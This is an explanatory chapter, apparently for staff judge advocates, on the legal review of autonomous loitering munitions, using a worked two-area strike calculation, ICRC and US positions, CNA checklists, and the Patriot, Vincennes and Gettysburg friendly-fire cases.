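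The enemy will try to deceive the munitions, and the lawyer should ask how. A decoy in an empty field wastes a munition but harms nobody. Deception becomes a legal problem when it may cause strikes on civilians, as when the enemy drives its tanks among civilian cars or makes civilian trucks look like tanks. The ICRC expects users to know how a weapon's sensors respond to such measures, much as they need to know that smoke can defeat a laser-guided bomb. If intelligence officers report a trick that endangers civilians and nobody has tested the munition against it, the brigade should not launch.

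Finally, the lawyer asks whether another available weapon would do less harm to civilians. Article 57 of the Protocol requires feasible precautions, meaning those that are practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. The ICRC argues that if another weapon would have allowed a precaution, a commander cannot excuse omitting it on the ground that the autonomous weapon made it impossible. Between two autonomous weapons, the commander may also have to choose the one that an operator can stop quickly. The autonomous weapon can be the less harmful choice, for example if the only alternative is an artillery barrage across the whole area. But if a drone crew could find and destroy the same tanks in time and with less danger to civilians, the brigade should send the crew.

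### The same munition in two areas

The weapon's suitability for each of the two areas in the invented mission depends heavily on how many civilian vehicles are there. The staff calculates the expected number of correct strikes by multiplying the number of tanks by the 90% recognition rate from the tests, and the expected number of wrong strikes by multiplying the number of civilian vehicles by the 1% error rate.

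| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected strikes on tanks | 12 × 0.90 = 10.8 | 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 |
| Expected strikes on civilian vehicles | 200 × 0.01 = 2 | 800 × 0.01 = 8 |
| Share of strikes that hit tanks | 10.8 ÷ 12.8 = 84% | 1.8 ÷ 9.8 = 18% |

These figures are averages over many such missions. In Area A, the brigade would destroy more than five tanks for each civilian vehicle it struck, while in Area B, with the same munition, it would strike more than four civilian vehicles for each tank it destroyed.

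With these error rates, wrong strikes outnumber correct ones once an area has more than 90 civilian vehicles for each tank. Area A has about 17 and Area B has 400. To make Area B as favourable as Area A, engineers would have to cut the misidentification rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,400. The brigade could more easily choose another area or another weapon.

The calculation assumes that the error rates from the tests hold in both areas. If Area B contains more construction machinery than the test range did, the 1% rate would be too low. It also assumes that the staff has counted the vehicles correctly. If a market day brings another 400 cars into Area B, the brigade should expect four more wrong strikes.

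It also assumes that one munition dives at each vehicle the system classifies as a tank, and that the system examines each vehicle only once. Munitions that circle for 40 minutes may well pass over the same road several times. If the system examined each civilian vehicle five times and its errors were independent, the chance that it would mistake a given vehicle for a tank at least once would rise to 4.9%. In Area B, about 39 civilian vehicles would then trigger a strike, nearly twice the number of munitions the brigade has. The errors would probably not be independent, since a truck that looks like a tank on the first pass is likely to look like one on the next, so 39 is pessimistic. But the lawyer should still ask the engineers how often the system examines each vehicle.

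Given these numbers, the lawyer should advise against releasing the munitions over Area B. Area A is a harder decision, because no rule of law makes 84% sufficient and the two civilian vehicles likely to be hit may have families in them. Trumbull considers his own munition's error rate for school buses unacceptable at first sight, but he would reduce the danger by flying at night, when the buses are empty, and by keeping the munition 500 feet away from schools. The brigade could also release its munitions at night. If Area A then had only 50 civilian vehicles on its roads, the expected number of wrong strikes would fall from 2 to 0.5, provided that the munition works as well in the dark.

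### Doubt, precautions and timing

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure whether the person is one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Since 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has also told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

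The law does not express this doubt as a percentage. The ICRC asks whether the indicators are sufficient to warrant an attack in the given situation. Trumbull stresses that the law does not require commanders to be certain, only to make a reasonable assessment in good faith from the information they have or should have.

The software's classification of a vehicle cannot by itself remove doubt about what the vehicle is. When the munition classifies a vehicle as a tank, it is right 84% of the time in Area A but only 18% of the time in Area B. If a scout in Area B put the chance that a vehicle was a tank at less than one in five, a commander who fired at it would have great difficulty defending the decision. A commander who releases the munitions in Area B accepts those odds for every vehicle the munitions attack.

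Article 57 also requires attackers to verify targets and to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC concludes from the duty to cancel that instructions issued before the attack are not enough on their own. It also says that a technical feature, such as a mechanism that deactivates the weapon, does not by itself satisfy Article 57.

Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when the brigade launches the munitions or when a munition selects a vehicle. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because people have no later opportunity to assess the strike, and it treats each engagement as a separate attack. On this view, the commander must be satisfied at launch that every strike the munitions might make, anywhere in the area and at any time during the 40 minutes, would be lawful.

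The commander also has to judge proportionality at launch, which depends on which strikes are assessed together. The United States and at least ten other countries assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this for concerted strikes, such as those on several radars of one air-defence system, as long as the whole attack is a finite event with defined limits. If the 12 tanks in Area A are preparing an assault together, the commander can consider the advantage of disrupting it, but should weigh the strikes on the two tanks in Area B separately if those tanks are unrelated.

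A judgement that was sound at launch may be out of date when the munition strikes. A tank might be in an open field when the brigade launches, then drive into a village twenty-five minutes later and stop beside a crowded house, where a munition identifies it and dives. Testers would count the strike as a success because the munition identified its target correctly. But the commander judged the likely harm to civilians on the assumption that the tanks would be in open country. The 10.8 "correct" strikes expected in Area A are therefore correct only as identifications, and some could still cause excessive harm.

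Whether this attack was lawful depends on what the commander could reasonably have foreseen. If the village lies on the only road through the area, the commander should have considered before launch that the tank might enter it. An operator who sees the tank enter the village must call off the strike if the harm would be excessive. If nobody is watching, the commander cannot count on a later cancellation to make the plan lawful.

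The law forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight because of surrender, wounds or sickness. A soldier can gain this protection within seconds by surrendering, but there is no single agreed way to signal surrender. According to the ICRC, some countries, including Belgium and France, regard a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, regard it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC adds that a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much the same in sensor data as one who is lifting a weapon to fire.

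The brigade's munitions look for tanks, but they could still hit people who are surrendering. If a crew climbs out of its tank with raised hands, the tank still matches the target profile and is still a military objective, but the people standing next to it have surrendered. The lawyer should ask whether anyone would see this in time. If not, the commander should consider how likely surrender is while the munition is searching. Surrender may be very likely when an enemy unit is collapsing, which would be a good reason to use a weapon whose crew can see the target.

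### Whether to exclude some uses altogether

Even a correctly identified target can be unlawful to strike, so some governments and organisations want to rule out certain uses in advance instead of leaving them to each commander. The ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to target people. It would allow all other autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

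That restriction would exclude Area A as well as Area B. The ICRC also believes that existing law forbids commanders from activating a weapon against military vehicles if they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. Area A appears to fail this test because civilian vehicles are expected to trigger two strikes there. Trumbull's approach might permit the mission in Area A once the brigade had done enough to reduce the danger. Both approaches lead to the same advice about Area B, so the dispute matters most for missions like the one in Area A.

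The ICRC argues for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people because a person's legal status depends on conduct and intent, which a general target profile cannot capture. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy may lose protection during the theft. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violating the law. If an army released large numbers of these weapons and they could not recognise surrender, there might be no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none. The ICRC also gave an ethical reason for the ban, the need to safeguard humanity, in a statement by its former president Peter Maurer.

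The ICRC opposes unpredictable weapons because commanders cannot anticipate their effects. It counts among these systems that keep learning after activation, and probably complex swarms, whose members can interact in ways nobody planned. It also cites two precedents. States restricted landmines in 1980 and 1996, but most of them decided that this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. By contrast, states banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle, and that ban has worked well.

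The United States prefers to rely on the existing law of armed conflict and argues that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. Trumbull, who writes in a personal capacity, defends the legal part of this position. He argues that other weapons also involve uncertainty, since circumstances can change while a long-range missile is in flight. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the weapon, how the operator uses it and the surroundings. A ban on a whole category of weapons would therefore also prevent some lawful attacks, including some that might harm fewer civilians than the alternative.

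A supporter of the ban can reply that precision does not settle whether a person may lawfully be attacked. A weapon that targets soldiers very accurately would also hit a soldier who surrendered a moment ago. Defenders of the American position can answer that an artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either, and that soldiers in a trench might prefer a weapon that spares the village behind them. But a person chooses where and when the shell will land and can hold fire on seeing a white flag. With an autonomous weapon, the commander may not know whom it will strike.

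The claim about precision also needs a comparison. An autonomous munition may be more precise than an artillery barrage and less precise than a drone crew that checks each vehicle. In Area B, the munition would probably do more harm than the drone crew.

Much of the disagreement is about what the law of armed conflict regulates. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe two readings. On the first, the law regulates only effects, so an army may use any combination of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the second, it also requires people to make certain evaluations and judgements themselves. Better sensors could eventually overcome an objection about effects, but they could not replace a judgement that the law reserves for people. Boulanin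 and colleagues find no general answer in the law to how much human involvement it requires.

The United States and the ICRC are closer on unpredictable weapons than their positions on a treaty suggest. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests and evidence that a weapon works as planned, and few American lawyers would approve a weapon whose effects nobody could foresee. They would still disagree with the ICRC about how much uncertainty is acceptable.

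The ICRC's case is strongest for weapons that target people, since nobody has shown that a sensor can reliably recognise surrender in battle. American policy already treats people somewhat differently from objects. Its exemptions for human-supervised defensive weapons do not cover weapons that select people as targets. The case for excluding every place that contains a civilian object is weaker, because such a rule would forbid an attack on a tank column in a desert if there were one distant farmhouse, even if the munition had never mistaken a building for a tank.

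Neither proposed prohibition binds the United States today, but a staff judge advocate can still use the reasons behind them. If a plan would send autonomous weapons against people, the lawyer should ask how the weapon or its operator would recognise someone who is surrendering or wounded, and should advise against the plan if nobody has a convincing answer.

### CNA's questions for commanders

The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a federally funded research centre that works for the US Navy, has turned many of these concerns into a checklist. For *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) gathered 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, some of them by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. They removed duplicates and points unrelated to law, ethics or autonomy, then sorted the remaining "risk elements" into 13 "dimensions", such as "necessity of autonomy"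 and "command and control". The total is 565 risk elements in the main text, but 559 in an abstract on the report's documentation page.

Each risk element is a question, and most have a yes-or-no answer. One is whether the system can report a malfunction to its operator. If the commander is sure that it can, even when the enemy jams the radio, there is no such risk. Otherwise the commander has to reduce the risk, accept it or leave the weapon behind. Stumborg and colleagues suggest that the staff judge advocate choose the relevant questions with the staff's technical and operational experts, find out which precautions are feasible, and advise the commander. The following questions, shortened here, would be useful for Area B.

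| Dimension | Question | Answer for Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity of autonomy | Could the unit carry out the operation without an autonomous weapon? | Probably, because a drone crew could look for two tanks |
| Protected persons and objects | Can the unit confine the weapon to an area with only enemy combatants or military objects? | No, because the area has 800 civilian vehicles |
| Human-machine teaming | Does the unit know the false-positive rate, and is it below a limit set in advance? | The rate is 1%, but nobody has set a limit |
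| Mission duration and geographic extent | If a verified target leaves the area, can the weapon still attack it? | Unknown, so the lawyer should ask the engineers |

The question about false positives shows a weakness of the yes-or-no format. If the brigade had set a limit of 2%, it could answer "yes" for both areas, even though most strikes in Area B would hit civilian vehicles. For the answer to be useful, the lawyer has to combine the error rate with the number of vehicles.

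Other questions concern whether the system can estimate civilian harm or assess the military necessity of an attack. Even if it can, people must make the legal judgement, and Stumborg and colleagues agree that only people can be accountable for it. Under the advice to reduce or accept each risk, a commander may accept the risk of losing a munition, but accepting the risk that an attack is unlawful does not make it lawful.

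Some questions are most useful years before a mission, such as whether the system can recognise protective symbols like a red cross or red crescent. Stumborg and colleagues show how a contracting officer could turn this question into a requirement for the supplier. If nobody set that requirement when the department bought the munition, the brigade's lawyer may learn before launch that it lacks this ability but can do little to add it.

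The list does not rank its questions, because their importance depends on the mission. Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could use all of them every time. A brigade lawyer with an hour before launch needs a much shorter list, preferably one the staff drew up and tried out while the troops trained with the munition.

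## How the weapon decides, and how it goes wrong

One of CNA's questions is whether the system can report a malfunction to its operator. But a munition can also strike the wrong vehicle when every part of it is working, and then there is no malfunction to report.

A malfunction occurs when a hardware or software part fails to work as designed. If a fin jams and one of the brigade's munitions crashes into a field, it has malfunctioned. If a munition dives at a delivery van in Area A, where the test results predicted two such strikes on average, the strike is probably an expected error. Unexpected behaviour, which neither the tests nor the mission plan predicted, can occur with or without a malfunction.

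Suppose farmers in Area A start their harvest on the morning of the mission, and within ten minutes the munitions dive at six combine harvesters. The cameras, software and warheads all work as built. The software had learned from its training pictures to associate tanks with large, hot, slow vehicles on open ground, and nobody had tested it on harvesters. The commander had accepted a risk that was small when averaged over all the traffic in the area, but the risk to the farmers was much larger.

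A malfunction that nobody foresaw is also unexpected behaviour, but some malfunctions are predictable. In any large batch of munitions, some will fail to explode, so planners can allow for duds. The lawyer mostly needs to know which failures someone predicted before launch, because a commander can only weigh a risk that someone has described.

### From sensor to strike

Letendre explains a robot's control system to lawyers by comparing it to a loop that American officers learn in training: observe, orient, decide, act. The robot's controller compares what the robot is doing with what it is supposed to do and picks an action to reduce the difference. The sensors then detect the result, and the loop starts again. A complex robot runs thousands of these loops at once. In one of the brigade's munitions, a loop might begin when the sensors detect a warm shape on a road.

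Letendre would have the lawyer ask about a robot's perceptual space, her term for the full range of data its sensors can gather. Her example is a robot with only a thermal camera, which registers temperatures but no visual images, distances or speeds. If the brigade's munition had only such a camera, it might miss a white flag or a red cross painted on a truck, because neither is necessarily warmer than its surroundings. Military sensors can also detect infrared and radio signals that people cannot, so an operator's eyesight is a poor guide to what the weapon can tell apart. The lawyer should also ask about the internal sensors that monitor a robot's own condition, because a munition that cannot detect that its lens has fogged will keep classifying vehicles through it.

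The software builds a model of the weapon's surroundings from the sensor readings. The thermal robot's model would be a heat map, and the munition's might be little more than a position and a score for how closely the shape resembles a tank. The controller acts on this model, so a mistake in it can cause a wrong strike. Letendre traces the model's uncertainty to sensor noise and imprecise movement, as when a vehicle's wheels turn 49 degrees instead of 45. A map loaded beforehand can reduce this uncertainty.

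Letendre connects the model to the legal rule that lethal force requires a reasonable belief that the target is lawful. She wants the lawyer to find out whether the robot would tell combatants from civilians to the same standard of reasonableness as a person. The lawyer cannot determine this from a score alone and also needs to know what the score leaves out, such as the people standing next to the vehicle.

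The controller then has to choose an action. Letendre suggests asking engineers what type of control algorithm the system uses, why they chose it, and what behaviours the system is meant to achieve. A deliberative controller compares possible actions and picks the best one, which takes time and memory. A reactive controller responds almost by reflex. Hybrid controllers combine the two, while behaviour-based controllers work from goals such as following a lead vehicle or avoiding collisions. A reactive controller may suit a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but a munition that can search for 40 minutes has time to check a target again before it attacks. If its designers did not include that check, the lawyer should ask why.

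The list of behaviours can also show that a safeguard is missing. Wood (2026) points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without ever taking nearby civilians into account. Safeguards might make a system strike less reliably. If the brigade's munition only finds tanks and dives at them, it will dive at a tank parked outside a clinic even when it is working as designed.

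Behaviours can conflict. Letendre imagines an autonomous weapon with one behaviour that forbids firing at children and another that permits firing at anyone shooting at a friendly soldier. A gunman then opens fire while holding a child hostage. She describes two ways programmers can resolve the conflict. Under arbitration, the system picks one behaviour using a priority ranking, which can be fixed or change with the surroundings. Under cooperative control, the system combines votes from each behaviour to select an action.

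Both methods can fail in this case. If the rule about children always ranks first, the weapon does not fire and the soldier may die, and enemy fighters who notice will have a reason to take more hostages. If the rule about gunmen always ranks first, the weapon fires even when the soldier could have taken cover. With votes, the outcome may depend on how confidently the software recognises a small figure in poor light. The law sets no fixed ranking that a programmer could copy. The gunman is a lawful target, but the attacker must take feasible precautions and must not cause excessive harm to the child, and what is feasible or excessive depends on the facts at that moment. If the engineers say the weapon's ranking is fixed, the lawyer should advise against using it where such a conflict is likely.

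The munition's camera keeps producing new readings during the dive, and the lawyer should ask whether one of them can still stop the attack. Letendre also asks what information and conclusions the system shares with the operator, and which judgements it relies on the operator to make. An operator who sees the camera image might notice children climbing on the vehicle, but one whose screen shows only the word "tank" and a percentage cannot. She warns that as machines get faster, the people supervising them may become the weakest part of the system.

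Some systems also learn. Letendre asks what type of learning the system does, how it learns, and how a person can check whether it has learned the proper lessons. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives rewards or punishments, but it may fail to credit an action taken much earlier that contributed to the result. In supervised learning, an outside teacher, often another algorithm, marks the system's decisions as good or bad. Letendre also asks whether the operator has to tell the system that the battlefield has changed or the system can recognise the change itself.

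A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so it cannot learn from the result. The brigade could still send the munition's pictures back to the engineers as training data. If a clerk labels every vehicle that the munitions hit as a tank, including delivery vans, the engineers will train the next version to hit more vans.

### What machine learning has changed

In 2020 Letendre also told lawyers that engineers could not yet automate induction, the step from particular observations to a general conclusion. She took the claim from a 2014 engineering article by Steven Harris and Jennifer Narkevicius. In her example, a soldier sees a truck stop on the same road at the same time for five days. On the sixth day the driver runs away from it, and the soldier infers that it contains explosives. She wrote that computers were extremely good at deduction, which applies known facts to a new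 case, but could not infer an intention. She concluded that a fully autonomous weapon was not technically feasible.

That claim was already doubtful in 2020 and is now outdated, because machine learning is itself a form of induction. Engineers supply thousands of labelled pictures, and the software extracts a general pattern that it can apply to vehicles not shown in them. Some autonomous weapons also do not need to infer an intention. The Harpy, for example, selects radars by their signals. A lawyer can no longer assume that a person will make all such inferences, so the engineers have to explain how good the machine's inferences are and under what conditions they fail.

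Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, observe that a system trained on a large dataset sets part of its own program from the data, so neither users nor developers can fully trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. They describe recognition software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who reviews the video can catch the mistake, but in an autonomous weapon it could lead to a strike. Users may be unable to set limits that would prevent this because they do not know which mistakes are possible.

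Letendre's concern about intentions remains. Wood and Rebera contend that nobody could train a targeting system on every factor that might count against killing someone, and that people with good judgement notice such factors without being given rules. The staff judge advocate does not have to settle this philosophical argument, which test results could weaken. If the lawfulness of a strike depends on why a driver ran from a truck, the lawyer can ask for test results on that kind of judgement. If there are none, the plan should leave the judgement to a person.

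### Where surprises come from

The harvesters in Area A were a surprise because conditions there differed from those in the training data. Trumbull, writing for the Lieber Institute, notes that a weapon trained on synthetic data (artificial examples) may perform slightly differently in a new and changing environment. Even when performance changes only slightly overall, it can change a lot for a particular kind of vehicle. The lawyer should therefore ask where the training pictures came from, which season they show, and which local vehicles they leave out.

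An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. A decoy only has to reproduce what the weapon's sensors measure, so a metal frame with a heater inside might pass for a tank on a thermal camera even if it would not fool a soldier standing nearby. An enemy who works out how the software ranks its behaviours can also exploit that ranking, as the hostage case shows.

Learning and updates can make the weapon in the air different from the one officials approved, so retraining may require a new review. Trumbull treats learning during a mission as a separate source of uncertainty, because the weapon may change its behaviour without human input. Wood and Rebera add that if a system can rewrite its program while operating, nobody may be able to establish afterwards what code it was running. If the mission does not need the weapon to learn during operation, the brigade could ask the engineers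 to switch off learning before launch.

Systems that work well separately may behave differently together. Suppose one munition marks a vehicle as a tank and the others count that mark as evidence. If the mark is wrong, it could draw several munitions to the same vehicle, and testing one munition at a time would not reveal this problem.

Operators can be mistaken about the weapon's mode. If a lost radio link has switched the munitions to free search, but the crew believes they will still request consent, the crew will wait for a request that never comes. Other operators know the mode but rely on the automation more than is warranted. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, calls this automation bias. People with this bias monitor the system poorly and follow its recommendations without thinking. Hawley was trying to explain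 how Patriot, a US Army missile system, had come to shoot down friendly aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system of radars and missiles that can shoot down aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software's criteria for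 identifying such missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

The crew checked whether the aircraft was friendly. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends an aircraft a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, but the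 crew decided to fire.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. A minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery about the track. The inquiry also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since its flight path was about to change. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had complied with its rules of engagement.

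Ten days later, on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18 jets were returning to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings released by US Central Command. A Patriot battery mistook one jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre ordered two missiles to be launched, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The published summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile.

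Machine error and human error are easier to separate in the Tornado case. The aircraft's IFF malfunctioned. The Patriot's software misclassified the aircraft, but it did so by applying its criteria as built. People had made their mistakes much earlier, when they set those criteria, planned the air routes without regard to the batteries and trained the crews.

Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crew training and procedures did not account for it. The shootdown surprised the crew, but it should not have surprised the Army. The Army's own board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot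 officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied.

The Patriot's automatic mode was also poorly suited to the situation. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Operators trained to trust the software would be useful in a heavy missile attack, but here almost everything in the sky was friendly, much as almost everything on the roads of Area B is civilian. The encrypted IFF had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

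The Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage or loss of life. But by Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley wanted that too, along with much better training. He had reason to doubt that new equipment would be enough, because the conditions that lead to friendly fire still occurred too often in a later test of revised software.

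### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the Department of Defense released as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* recounts the inquiry's sequence of events. Iranian gunboats turned their guns on the Vincennes' helicopter, and the cruiser opened fire on them. A few minutes into the fight, at 9:47 a.m., the airliner, Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas. Over the next 3 minutes and 45 seconds, part of the crew in the command centre was still trying to sink the boats while others dealt with the approaching aircraft.

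The crew of the Vincennes mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship had Aegis, a network of radars and computers for defending ships against air attack. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* and other press accounts of the findings reported that the Aegis radar had not malfunctioned. The ship's computer records showed the aircraft climbing, and flying much slower than the crew believed. Operators had misread their screens and passed the wrong information to Captain Will Rogers, who ordered the launch of two missiles.

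Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Captain Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft was not joining the attack, and never received it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* also reports that the inquiry faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers. If Rogers was waiting for proof that the aircraft was harmless, as Crowe's account suggests, a misreading that agreed with his fears was unlikely to make him stop.

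The wrong identification was a human error, since the system held the correct data, but the equipment may have contributed to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that when Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci released the findings, he announced changes to the devices that display critical information on approaching targets. A correct altitude reading is of little help if a frightened operator cannot see at a glance whether it is rising.

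On the Vincennes, the operators' beliefs were already at odds with the machine's data, so telling them to trust the machine less, as a lawyer who had studied only the Patriot cases might, would not have helped. People also misidentify targets without any autonomous system. CNA (2018) attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. Operators therefore need something to check a first impression against, whether it came from the software or from themselves.

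### A recent shootdown in the Red Sea

On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Its crew had mistaken them for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed group in Yemen that was attacking the carrier's strike group. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

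The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, and its Link 16 data link, which shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working. A Navy officer told reporters the IFF problem involved software and affected other ships.

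Human failures also contributed to the shootdown. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the group's attack on the Houthis on 21 December, the day before the shootdown. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it.

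The table lists the weaknesses in these cases and a question that could have exposed each one in advance.

| Weakness | Source of the error | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The Patriot's missile criteria also fitted a descending Tornado | People set the criteria too broadly, and the software applied them as built | Which friendly aircraft will meet these criteria on their planned routes? |
| The Tornado's IFF failed without a warning | Machine | How will the crew find out if the identification equipment fails? |
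| The Patriot crew accepted a false classification | Human, after training that encouraged it | Which false alarms have the operators practised rejecting? |
| Patriot operators treated one another's reports as confirmation | Human, with an unexplained misreading behind it | Could the same mistake explain all the reports? |
| The Vincennes crew misread the airliner's flight | Human, perhaps made easier by the displays | Who compares the spoken report with the displayed height and speed? |
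| The Gettysburg's watch did not know about the IFF failure | Machine failure that people did not report properly | Which systems are working badly today, and does the person who may fire know? |

Asking the questions on Letendre's lists would have uncovered only some of this. Her questions about the operator's information come close to addressing the problem on the Vincennes, but she wrote mainly for lawyers talking to engineers about a design. The staff judge advocate also has to question the people who will operate the weapon, shortly before launch, because something such as a data link may have failed since the engineers gave their answers.

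The air-defence crews could at least query an identification signal. A farm truck in Area A transmits no such signal, so the munition can classify it only by its appearance. If the commander wants a second source of evidence, the brigade will have to provide it, for example by keeping a reconnaissance drone over the road.

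## What test results can show

On the test range, the munition recognised 90% of tanks and mistook 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. The staff can use these rates to judge how far the commander can trust the munition's own classification, but the commander also needs to know when it is likely to fail and whether the planned attack is lawful.

### Reliability, predictability and lawfulness

Reliability is how often a weapon does what its designers intended under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can foresee when and how it will fail. Before a mission, the staff judge advocate assesses whether a particular use of the weapon is lawful.

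A reliable weapon can still be unpredictable. Suppose a munition misidentifies only one civilian vehicle in 1,000, but the engineers cannot find anything the misidentified vehicles have in common. The commander then cannot predict which vehicles it will misidentify, so cannot keep it away from them. Another munition might misidentify one vehicle in 20, but only vehicles towing trailers. It is much less reliable, but the commander could use it with some confidence where there are no trailers.

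A weapon can also be reliable and predictable in an unlawful attack, since a munition that never misses a tank will dive at one parked beside a crowded house. An unreliable munition that overlooks half the tanks in an empty desert wastes the brigade's money but endangers no civilians, so the attack may be lawful.

*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 studies of trust in autonomous weapons. It describes a choice between treating such a weapon as a tool, which need only be reliable and predictable, and treating it as a moral agent, which would have to meet a higher standard. A lawyer who regards the munition as a tool can trust it without concluding that its use is lawful, because a soldier with a perfectly trustworthy rifle can shoot the wrong person. The review also found no practical method for software to reproduce the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires,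 but it covers studies only up to 2023, and software has improved since.

The Department of Defense's term "unintended engagement" covers both force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack and collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A strike on the right target can therefore count as one. If testers record only whether the munition selected a tank, they miss some of the engagements the department wants to reduce, so the lawyer should ask whether they also recorded what was near each tank.

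### Four kinds of testing

The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires verification, validation, developmental testing and operational testing.

| Method | What people want to find out | Example for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did the engineers build what the specification describes? | They check that the munition breaks off its dive when an operator orders it to |
| Validation | Does the weapon do what its users need? | They check that it finds tanks under trees, where the enemy hides them |
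| Developmental testing | Which faults remain in the design? | Engineers fly it past parked vehicles and correct the software when it errs |
| Operational testing | Can ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions? | Soldiers launch it at dusk against an opposing force with decoys and jammers |

A munition can pass verification and fail validation. If the specification covers only tanks in the open, a munition that meets it may still be the wrong weapon for a wooded area.

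The directive's testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. Testers must check that any AI is robust and that the weapon can withstand cyberattacks. They must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed and which may arise when parts of a system interact. If a later change creates a new operating state, such as a mode where the munition searches without a radio link, the department may require more tests in that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

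NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article about the order to update the directive, notes that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. It leaves those to guidance from the department's chief AI officer.

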